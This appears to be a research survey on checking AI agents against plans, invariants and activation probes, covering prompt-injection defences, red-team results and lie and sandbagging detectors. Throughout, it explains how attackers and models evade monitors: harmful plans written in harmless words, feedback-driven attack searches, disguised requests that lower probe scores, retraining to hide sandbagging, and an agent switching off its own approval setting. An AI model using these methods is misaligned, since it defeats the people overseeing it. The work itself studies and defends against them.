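An attacker with only one chance at the real agent may be able to practise on a copy. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. But the copy has to resemble the target. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine models, the attacks it found for one model did not always work on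 the other eight.

A model trying to evade its monitor may not know that the monitor exists, may have no copy of it to practise on, and usually can't see its score. Image tests that gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence therefore probably overstate how well such a model could evade its monitor on its own during a task. But the model can get that practice in training if developers reward it for finishing tasks without setting off alarms. The monitor's verdicts then shape its behaviour over many thousands of attempts, whether or not it knows about the monitor.

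### Problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the image detectors, argue that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for images. They observe that the image problem was about as simple as a security problem can be. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255, for example, and succeeded if the label was wrong. Researchers still hadn't solved it after a decade of work.

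Prompt injection is one of their case studies. The attacker's goal is often clear, such as getting an agent to send an unauthorised email, but the set of permitted attacks is not. In an image attack, an altered picture of a cat has to stay close to the original, because replacing it with a picture of a dog would not show that the classifier can be fooled. A web page has no original to stay close to, so the attacker can write anything on it, or mislead the agent gradually over several steps.

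This freedom makes the worst attacks harder to find. An agent may call several tools before it does any harm, and researchers often can't see the steps in between, so they struggle to improve their attacks. Because defenders can't reliably find the worst attacks, they mostly train their models on known ones.

Evaluation is harder for agents than for images because a realistic test needs a working imitation of the agent's tools and tasks, which takes a lot of work to extend. Companies also update their models and filters frequently, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

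The distance limit helped protect some image detectors, but attacks on monitors of agents have no such limit. The detectors trained to recognise trucks were relatively hard to fool because the attacker had to satisfy them with a picture that still looked like a dog. The closest equivalent for agents is that the harmful action still has to work. For example, a payment to the attacker must name an account the attacker can use, however innocent the surrounding text is.

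However, many harmful actions look normal. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker tried to get an email-sorting agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The agent routinely marked emails as read, and doing so here was harmful only because the user needed to see that message. A monitor would need information about what mattered to the user, which the form of the action doesn't provide.

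### Replies and newer evidence

Rando and colleagues also discuss the objection that preventing harmful answers may be easier than classifying images, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must still recognise a cat when there is one. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They are sceptical of methods that look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's activations, since similar methods detected altered images only until attackers adapted.

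Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones. Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions and recommend studying smaller problems with clear measures of success, such as one type of harm at a time.

The models themselves, at least, have clearly improved since then. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks. When Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack it in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, and the attacks that contestants had written in 2025 no longer worked. These tests used an attacker whose methods GPT-5.6 had trained on and a fixed set of old attacks, so a new attacker might do better. In tests with especially strong attacks or kinds of task held out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted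 between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

For separate monitors, the evidence looks much more like the image results. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors that classify text as a prompt injection or as harmless. Their search program, which received each detector's verdict and confidence score, succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. As with the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017, one attack could fool both the main model and its detector. Because the attacks used this feedback, the result is weaker evidence about a monitor that keeps its verdicts private.

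### Deciding whether an attack worked

A researcher can see at once whether a classifier gave the wrong label. But to decide whether a language model's answer is harmful, researchers often use another language model, called a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with people's ratings of 6,642 answers and found that the judges did little better than chance.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also shows that a poor judge can distort a ranking of attacks. One attack generates many answers and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. It looked like the strongest attack in one set of tests, but it was the weakest after a correction for the judge's false positives.

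The judges would probably do better on a normal mix of answers, because people rated only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Some researchers now check more carefully. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and includes a second judgment of every apparent success.

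Unreliable judges are a particular problem in tests of monitors. Rando and colleagues point out that a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because it blocks the answers the judge would count as harmful and misses the same ones the judge misses. An agent's actions are easier to check than its answers. In 39 of their 41 scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and needed a language model only to judge the reply.

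Fixed tests also go out of date as models and attacks change. Gray Swan has therefore run new rounds of the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Measuring the cost without a distortion

Attacks on agents have no distortion to measure, so the cost of faking has to be stated in other units.

**Lost task success.** An attack that evades a monitor may leave the model less able to do what the attacker wants. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss by training or instructing models to refuse harmless questions, such as maths problems, and then using jailbreaks to get answers. Since the problems had known solutions, they could check whether the answers were right. If $U_0$ is the share of correct answers from the unrestricted model and $U_1$ is the share among the answers obtained with a jailbreak,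 the loss is

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{U_0 - U_1}{U_0}.$$

A model that normally answers 90% of questions correctly but only 45% under a jailbreak has lost half its accuracy. Some jailbreaks reduce the model's accuracy in maths by up to 92%, while others barely reduce it.

More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of mostly biological questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

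Zhu and colleagues also tested the strongest known attack on the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests and answers. It evaded them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. More successful versions of the attack did not reduce accuracy further, so by this measure evading the classifiers had almost no effect on the models' abilities. Performance may fall more in agents, since a mistake in one step can spoil later ones. In a preliminary test on one agentic task, a group of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average.

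The jailbreak tax includes any ability lost in overcoming the model's own refusals, so it doesn't exactly measure the ability lost by faking the invariant. To isolate the monitor's effect, a tester would compare an attack that evades the monitor with one that ignores it.

An adversary may be able to avoid an alarm only by doing less damage. Suppose an agent could leak 1,000 customer records at once, but the monitor would detect a leak of more than ten a day. The agent could still leak them all, but it would need 100 days, which gives the defender more time to find out. Measuring how much harm an agent can do undetected is similar to measuring how far an attacker can raise the water in a tank without setting off an alarm. This measure suits a model that acts against its users, because such a model may be able to do the task itself easily and only have to limit how much harm it does.

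**Extra attempts.** A monitor may force an attacker to try more often. In the graphical interface tests that VentureBeat describes, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. How much this helps depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose each attempt has a probability $a$ of succeeding undetected and a probability $b$ of raising an alarm, and otherwise has no effect. An attacker who can ignore alarms will eventually succeed. If the first alarm ends the attack, the chance of ever succeeding is

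$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ is 4% and $b$ is 36%, the result is 10%. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the defender acts on every alarm, which is practical only if false alarms are rare.

In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, contestants could write only part of one email, file or web page. GPT-Red could usually change one tool's output or a few unprotected files, but not the user's trusted instructions. If a monitor compares the agent's actions with something the attacker can't change, the attacker has to gain control of another channel, much as an attacker on a power grid has to reach more meters. But a model that writes its own plan and final report already controls both.

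## Can an agent's actions be checked against its stated plan?

Checking an agent's actions against a plan helps only if the adversary couldn't write the harmful step into the plan. Its value therefore depends on who writes the plan and when. Designers have tried three arrangements.

An agent states a running plan as it acts, and a second model judges whether its actions match. Jia and colleagues' adherence judge can be used this way. A planner writes an advance plan from the user's request before reading any untrusted text, as in PlanGuard. A program plan is code, which an ordinary interpreter runs while blocking every call the code doesn't make. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems that enforce rules outside the model. One of them, CaMeL, uses this kind of interpreter and also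 labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it.

### Paying a bill from an email

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Dongol (2026) considers several versions of this invoice in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*. An attacker, Mallory, might make the invoice name her own account as the payee, add an instruction to pay her £1,000 as well, or add an instruction to delete the email afterwards. The last row of the table adds a case where the harm is already in the plan.

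| What goes wrong | Running plan | Advance plan | Program plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email says to delete it afterwards | Missed if the agent adds this to its plan | Blocked, because the plan has no deletion | Blocked |
| The email says to pay Mallory too | Missed if the agent adds this to its plan | Blocked only if the monitor checks the number of payments or the payee | Blocked, because the code pays once |
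| The invoice names Mallory as the payee | Missed | Missed unless the monitor knows Bob's account | Missed unless a separate rule limits payees |
| The plan itself includes paying Mallory | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A harmful plan carried out faithfully passes all three checks, and an agent that keeps a running plan can write one at any time. It might write "pay Bob's invoice, then settle the balance with Mallory", do exactly that, and get the judge's top score. The cost of faking is 1, because the only extra step is describing the harmful act in harmless words. An agent that has fallen for a prompt injection can do the same if it updates its plan after reading the email that contains the injection.

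A second judge could rate the plan, but it would have to recognise a bad plan from its content, which the invariant check was meant to avoid. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that earlier defences failed partly because they looked for known attack patterns instead of checking whether each embedded instruction was relevant to the user's task. Checking relevance is better, but a payment to the wrong supplier looks relevant to a request to pay a bill, so the judge would also need to know whom the user owes.

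Planning in advance doesn't help if the same untrustworthy model writes the plan and does the work. A defender could have a more trusted model write the plan, but that model must be capable enough to plan the task.

### Running the agent again without the request

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, several of which try to keep a model to its user's task. They used four kinds of attacker: a program that follows gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a search program in which a language model rewrites promising attempts, and more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. Attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

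One of the simplest defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model doesn't lose track of it. A fixed attack succeeded at most 25% of the time against each of the four models tested with this defence. The search program succeeded at least 95% of the time against three models and 69% against the fourth, GPT-5 Mini.

Two of the twelve defences rely on information that the attacker is not supposed to have. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the suspect text and tells it to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to write text that let the detector repeat the key but still made the main model do a different task, such as sorting spam when the user had asked whether a message was positive or negative. The text passed the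 detector every time, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

The other is an agreement check with an unusual twist, because agreement is the sign of trouble. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, observed that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the planted text and hardly on the user's request. MELON therefore runs the agent twice:

1. In the original run, the agent sees the user's request and everything its tools have returned, and proposes its next tool calls.
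2. In the masked run, it sees the same tool results, but with a neutral request in place of the user's, such as to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it.
3. MELON stores every call from the masked run, because an agent in the original run may finish the user's task before it turns to the planted one.
4. If a call in the original run closely resembles a stored call, MELON raises an alarm.

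In the invoice example, the masked agent has no reason to pay Bob because it isn't given the request. If the email also contains an instruction to pay Mallory, the agent proposes that payment in both runs, and MELON blocks it.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, four fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 16% of the time on average without a defence and 0.24% of the time with MELON. The check doubled the number of model calls, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 80% to 68%. MELON raised a false alarm on nine of 97 ordinary tasks, and in all nine the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions stored somewhere else, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real risks rather than errors.

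They also give a proof that errors become rare if MELON uses many neutral requests and averages the results. Suppose each masked run gives a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if the average of $n$ scores exceeds $\theta$. If an attack's expected score $\mu$ is above $\theta$, then

$$P(\text{missed}) \le e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}.$$

With an expected score of $\mu = 0.7$, a threshold of $\theta = 0.5$ and 100 neutral requests, the chance of missing the attack is at most about 0.03%. But an attacker who knows the check will look for text whose expected score is below $\theta$. The same inequality then bounds the chance of an alarm, so adding more requests makes the monitor more likely to miss the attack.

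Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B even when it had no information about the defence, because it happened to find text that caused the harmful call only in the original run. When it also had information about how MELON worked, it succeeded 95% of the time. The table gives the program's results on four models, including the median number of attempts before the first success, excluding cases with no success in 800 attempts.

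| Model | Success without a defence | Success with MELON | Attempts without a defence | Attempts with MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 89% | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 71% | 58 | 110 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 95% | 14 | 13 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 96% | 84% | 37 | 77 |

Faking took at most about 2.1 times as many attempts as not faking. The ratio for Llama is slightly below 1, which is impossible for the true ratio but possible in these measurements because the search involves chance and the medians leave out failures.

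MELON did better against people who hadn't been told about it. In one task from the competition, it lowered the share of successful submissions on five of six models, for example from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. Contestants still produced 69 successful attacks on it. Keeping the design secret may not help for long, because software can now do much of the work of adapting attacks. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code worked out the hidden prompts and assumptions in the code of MELON, Data Sentinel and a third defence, then wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

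MELON compares two answers that both depend on the attacker's material, as does the comparison of a recording with its first half. It also checks only tool calls. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 fixed attacks that had evaded MELON and found that 73% did their harm through the agent's written reply, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

### Attackers who learn from failed attempts

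In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 945 contests across 21 scenarios. The attacking model wrote text for the defending model to read, saw the reply, and could try up to 15 times. The defending model started each attempt with no memory of the previous ones.

Attackers never succeeded on the first attempt against Opus or GPT-5.4, and succeeded 1% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising.

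Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and in none when they had the same number of attempts but no history. Memory also helped the defender in another test, where attackers succeeded 57% of the time against models that forgot each attempt and 31% of the time against models that remembered them. A monitor that checks each session separately doesn't use this evidence from earlier attempts.

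Jain and colleagues also tried holding a model to its original task informally, by adding a paragraph that told it to prefer the original instructions when later text contradicted them. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In a scenario where attackers forged a change to a reviewer's score, successful attacks fell from 13 out of 45 to none. But where the model had to keep a password secret, attackers succeeded 18 times out of 45 with or without the paragraph, perhaps because a model can reveal a password without contradicting its task.

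The models in these contests had no working tools, and a program checked their written output instead. The results show how much attackers learn from repeated attempts, but they don't measure how well a plan monitor would stop the resulting actions.

### Comparing the agent with a run that ignores injections

If the plan is fixed in advance, a defender can compare the agent's actions with what it would have done had it never obeyed untrusted text. Dongol makes this comparison precise with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor. The reference agent reads untrusted text as data, such as the amount on an invoice, but never follows instructions in it. Dongol's earlier work used this comparison to find leaks of private data, and *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* extends it to harmful actions.

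Let $T(r)$ be the trusted inputs in a run $r$, such as the user's request, and let $R(r)$ be the full record of trusted inputs and actions in order. An agent has relative integrity if, for any two of its runs,

$$T(r_1) = T(r_2)\ \text{ and }\ R(r_1) \ne R(r_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{the reference agent can produce both } R(r_1) \text{ and } R(r_2).$$

If something other than the trusted inputs changed what the agent did, the reference agent must be able to do the same thing after reading some untrusted text. The order of events matters because an attacker could delay a payment until after the user had cancelled it. The list of actions would be the same, but a reference agent that respects cancellations could never make the payment after the cancellation.

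Under this definition, an invoice that tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory does not count as a successful attack, because the reference agent would make the same payment if the payee field named her. An extra payment does count, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice.

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well, and the agent pays the attacker before paying the bill. The monitor in Dongol's model allows both calls because the task needs the payment tool. The extra payment reveals nothing private, so the earlier test for leaks also misses it. The violation appears only when one compares the whole run with the plan, which has a single payment. Control-flow integrity has a similar gap because it can permit every jump in a harmful sequence.

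Limiting the agent to one payment wouldn't be enough, because the injected payment could come first and the monitor would then block Bob's. Dongol considers two other fixes. One, which Dongol calls a fence, withdraws the payment tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, but this also stops the agent from paying the real bill. The other allows payments only to the user's known billers. This lets the agent pay the real bill and blocks payments to unlisted accounts, but an injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller twice.

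Dongol proved in the earlier paper that a fence can prevent injections from adding any leaks, whatever the plan. The proof assumes that the fence withdraws every tool an injection could call before the agent can act on untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. The timing is essential because an agent that reads an email while it still has those tools could obey the email before they are locked. The newer paper extends the result to harmful actions, and a proof-checking program verified both results.

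The theorem assumes that trusted software runs the plan, that each injection causes a single call, and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a model that decides when to misbehave by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses. It is therefore much stronger evidence about outside attackers than about a model that is itself the adversary.

The agent must also be unable to change the monitor's settings. In a 2025 vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, the agent needed the user's approval to run commands but could edit files in the workspace without it. One of those files contained a setting that turned approvals off, so the agent could change that setting and then run commands without approval.

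A plan can also leave a decision to the model. Dongol describes a support desk whose plan is to ask a model whether an email contains the customer's credential and to send the order details if it does. If the model accepts an email that only claims to be verified, the agent sends the details to the wrong person while following the plan exactly. The fix is to have the model extract the credential and let ordinary code compare it with the right one.

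Relative integrity doesn't protect against a harmful plan either. An agent that pays both Bob and Mallory regardless of the invoice passes the check, because its trusted inputs fully determine what it does. Dongol classes this as a bug in the plan, not a vulnerability to injection. This is reasonable when the adversary is an outsider, but an adversary who writes the plan can put the attack in it.

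### Drift made of permitted actions

Paying twice is a small example of harm that no single action reveals. According to a theorem in *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026), if a monitor judges each action separately against fixed rules, nobody can tell from its alarms whether an agent's behaviour as a whole is still what its operators approved.

For example, suppose a monitor blocks any payment above £100, and the operators also expect the agent to spend less than £500 a month. One payment of £90 is acceptable, but ten in a month exceed the limit. The monitor raises no alarm in either case, so no later analysis of its alarms can distinguish the two. The proof likewise relies on finding an acceptable and an unacceptable sequence of actions that produce the same output from the monitor.

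The theorem's stated conditions are too weak to guarantee that such a pair exists, because they require only that some sequences are acceptable and others aren't. If the acceptable sequences are exactly those with no forbidden action, the alarms identify them perfectly. The proof avoids this case by assuming that the unacceptable sequence breaks a limit on the sequence as a whole, and still breaks it after permitted actions replace the forbidden ones. With that assumption, the theorem is true but not very surprising, since a monitor that doesn't track a total can't enforce a limit on it.

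Fernandez also writes that every practical enforcement system known to the author judges actions one at a time. Many permission checks do, but there are plenty of exceptions. The intrusion detector that Wagner and Soto attacked examined runs of six system calls, and the better monitors in Urbina and colleagues' water plant kept a running total. Dongol's monitors can count calls and withdraw tools. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a proof of concept that learns how an agent moves between states and estimates, for instance, how likely the agent is to finish its task, though nobody tested it against an adversary.

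Fernandez's simulations ran for 3,000 steps without an alarm, but they can't support the theorem because the rules could never have raised one. The rules prohibited two tools that the simulated agents didn't have and more than ten levels of delegation, while the agents never went beyond five.

The proposed remedy is more useful. It records the agent's mix of tools and depth of delegation during the first 50 steps, then measures how far later behaviour departs from that record. In the 300-step simulations, the measure crossed its threshold between 80 and 208 steps after the drift began. Keeping the record fixed matters because a detector that keeps updating its baseline can incorporate the drift into it. In one simulation, the score from such a detector peaked at 0.39, then fell to 0.27 while the agent was still drifting.

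This remedy is a property check, and Fernandez didn't test it against anyone trying to evade it. One extra payment would barely change the mix of tools. An agent that knew about the check could probably also add harmless calls to keep the mix normal, as Wagner and Soto did with system calls. A limit on total spending would be harder to evade, because harmless calls don't reduce the total.

### What a fixed plan costs

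Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems decide which calls to make before they read the attacker's text, so the text can't add any. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing them on tasks where the right action depends partly on what the agent reads. They also warn that such defences suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce an agent's usefulness.

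Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. That tradeoff may be reasonable for an agent that handles payments. But the average doesn't show how CaMeL handles tasks for which nobody can write a full plan in advance, such as "do everything on my to-do list". The same kind of task caused MELON's false alarms. Dongol's comparison doesn't apply to an agent that chooses each call as it goes, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare it with.

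A more flexible option is to write rules for individual tool calls instead of a complete plan. In Progent, a language model writes these rules and ordinary software enforces them. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they tried only one handwritten attack template. They point out that most defences of this type have been tested mainly on fixed attacks, as were the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

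Another option is to let the agent choose its actions and ask the user to approve the risky ones. Dongol's models show that the approval has to cover the exact call. Suppose Alice approves a reply and the monitor treats this as permission to use the email tool once. An injection can make the agent use that permission to send her private data instead, and the monitor then blocks the reply she approved. Approving the exact text prevents this, but Alice then has to read every message before the agent sends it.

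## Can a model's internal state be checked against what it says?

An agent that writes its own plan can describe a harmful step in harmless words and then follow the plan exactly. Its activations might still reveal the deception. If a probe can detect when a model says something it believes to be false, a monitor can compare the probe's reading with the model's statement and raise an alarm when they conflict.

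### Turning a probe into an agreement check

To train a probe, developers label a set of texts, for example as honest or dishonest, run the model on each one and save the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they did this at Google to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest of their probes takes the activations $x_j$ at one middle layer for each of a text's $n$ tokens and calculates an average score:

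$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j + b.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the score is high for one label and low for the other. The model itself doesn't change. The developers then choose a threshold using separate examples.

Averaging works badly when a harmful request is a small part of a long text. The simple probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests missed only 3%. It averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result.

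These probes read users' requests, so they perform property checks. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, turn a probe into an agreement check by adding a question after the model's reply, such as "Did you respond truthfully?" They write in the answer "Yes" on the model's behalf and record the probe's score for lying, then do the same with "No":

$$\text{contrast} = p(\text{lie} \mid \text{“Yes”}) - p(\text{lie} \mid \text{“No”}).$$

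The contrast should be negative after an honest reply, when "No" is the lie, and positive after a dishonest reply, when "Yes" is the lie. The invariant is that the probe's reading matches the stated answer, so a model that answers "Yes" with a high contrast violates it. Subtracting one score from the other also cancels anything in the conversation that raises both equally.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on about 153,000 conversations. In some, an honest reply came before a lie about it, and in others a dishonest reply came before an admission, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising a dishonest first reply. They then tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a side task. In one set of scenarios, their best probe ranked 98.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. At a false-positive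 rate of 1%, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a language-model monitor did. They set the detection thresholds for that comparison on the same data they tested on, so the false-positive rate could be higher in practice.

### Why activations look harder to fake than text

A model under pressure to avoid suspicion can change its words, but it is less clear how it could change its activations, because it also needs them to do its work. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI deception team, 2026) argues that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But to lie only when it won't be caught, or to invent plausible excuses, it probably has to keep track of the truth it is hiding.

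This argument assumes that the model can't do the harm without using the signal the probe reads. If some internal states allow the same harm without producing the signal, the model can use one of those instead. The assumption also fails if the probe reads something that merely accompanies lying, or if the model can do the harm without lying.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that probes often detect something other than honesty. In one test of earlier probes, the prompt asked for a sum such as 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The researchers then filled in either the correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", or a wrong answer in square brackets, "[11]". All but one of the probes usually rated the wrong sum as more honest. Those probes seem to have learned to recognise whether an answer follows instructions, which usually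 goes along with honesty.

Another test used personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. For Llama 3.3 70B, the table shows how often three earlier probes and a new one rated the true answer as more honest than the false one.

| What the probe trained on | True answer from the normal assistant, false answer from the persona | Both answers after the persona's instructions | Only the false answer follows the format |
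|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 90% | 89% | 11% |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 90% | 33% | 14% |
| Paired honest and dishonest replies | 91% | 90% | 3% |
| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The "Did you lie?" probe did well when the instructions alone revealed which answer was false, and worse than chance when they didn't. The new probe, in the last row, was trained on cases in which following the instructions meant giving a false answer, so its perfect score on the format test is unsurprising. Its results on the personas are better evidence that this training helped. Other misleading signals probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for known misleading signals, but it ranked only 17% of pairs correctly when both answers followed the persona's instructions.

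An adversary who knows what a probe confuses with honesty could keep that signal normal while lying. A model might not need to hide a lie if its apparent beliefs depend on the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers. When the prompt said the user was on the free plan, the model also denied having the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials, the same as its false-positive rate, so an auditor who tested only the free plan would find nothing wrong. The model may not believe it has the goal in that role.

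### Outsiders who disguise their requests

An outsider can try to find a prompt that gets a harmful answer and a low probe score. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed reading the activations while the model produces the first few tokens of its reply, because they may look harmless before that. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code mean the paper's empirical results are not supported, so its figures are not evidence for or against the probe. The paper had reported that, on one model, the probe caught every attempt of two adaptive kinds, but only 65% when attackers searched for a low probe score, and that 30% of those attacks succeeded. On another model, it had reported that the probe flagged no adaptive attacks.

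The note keeps the paper's theoretical argument. If a monitor intervenes only when the activations at one layer differ from a harmless reference, it can't stop an attack whose activations match that reference, however often it checks. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show whether such attacks exist or how hard they are to carry out.

The Gemini probes give firmer evidence. Kramár and colleagues had another model disguise harmful requests and checked that the disguised versions still produced harmful answers. The table compares two of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to judge the same requests.

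| Monitor | Ordinary attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Ordinary long requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Probe that missed the fewest disguised attacks | 8.4% | 3.9% | 44.0% |

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of ordinary attacks, but disguising the requests raised the probe's miss rate by 34 percentage points and Gemini's by only 12. The third monitor did much better on misses, but its false alarms undercut that advantage. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

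The attacking model didn't tailor its requests to each monitor, so a more determined attacker might do better. In earlier experiments, Kramár and colleagues let the model see the results of its previous attempts, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt. Feedback helped attackers a great deal in Jain and colleagues' contests, so its failure to help here may have been due to a weakness in the attack.

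The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a combination that used the probe alone for clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination cost roughly a fiftieth as much as the language model alone and made slightly fewer errors, though the uncertainty in that difference was large. But an attack that gets a very low probe score would count as a clear case, so the language model would never check it.

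### What it costs to hide from a probe

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers can make a model's activations look harmless to a probe. But on the harder task of writing database queries, doing so lowered the quality of the model's work.

A tester can calculate that loss from faking like the jailbreak tax, but by comparing an attack that evades the probe with one that ignores it. If 80% of the queries work without evasion and 60% work with it, the loss is a quarter. An attacker who can test each query and try again needs about a third more attempts on average, which is a small burden. A model that secretly alters a company's records may have only one chance, and evasion would double its risk of failure from 20% to 40%.

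Evading the probe may hurt performance more on harder tasks because they leave the model fewer internal states to choose from. Many states may be able to produce a short harmful answer, whereas a complicated query requires the model to keep track of tables, columns and conditions, so fewer states can both produce it and look harmless. The difficulty of evasion should also depend on what the probe reads. In the linear example, avoiding the monitored direction greatly hindered the attack only if that direction lay close to the one the attack needed. A probe that reads information essential to the task should therefore be harder to evade than one that reads an incidental signal, including the random direction that developers train into a model for activation watermarking.

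The measured loss is only an upper bound on the loss needed to evade the probe, because a better search might find activations that pass it and reduce performance less. The loss might also shrink as models improve, since more capable models lose less accuracy under jailbreaks. And a loss on database queries doesn't protect against harms that take little skill, such as telling a user a simple lie.

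### A probe that had detected fine-tuning

Whoever trains a model can change its activations, but a probe can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, to fail maths problems only when the prompt said that the test was an external audit. In one version, the audit notice cut the model's accuracy from 50.5% to 2%.

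One of their monitors compared the text of the model's answers with and without the notice. At first it ranked 97.8% of pairs correctly. The researchers then retrained the model twice to evade the monitor, taking under four minutes each time. The figure fell to 56%, close to chance, while the model kept underperforming.

A probe trained on the first version of the underperforming model still separated the retrained model from the original perfectly. The probe might have been detecting fine-tuning of any kind, since the original model had received none, so this result is not strong evidence that activations are harder to disguise than text. When Soopal and colleagues fine-tuned two more models in the same way on harmless data, a probe of this type flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of those models' outputs.

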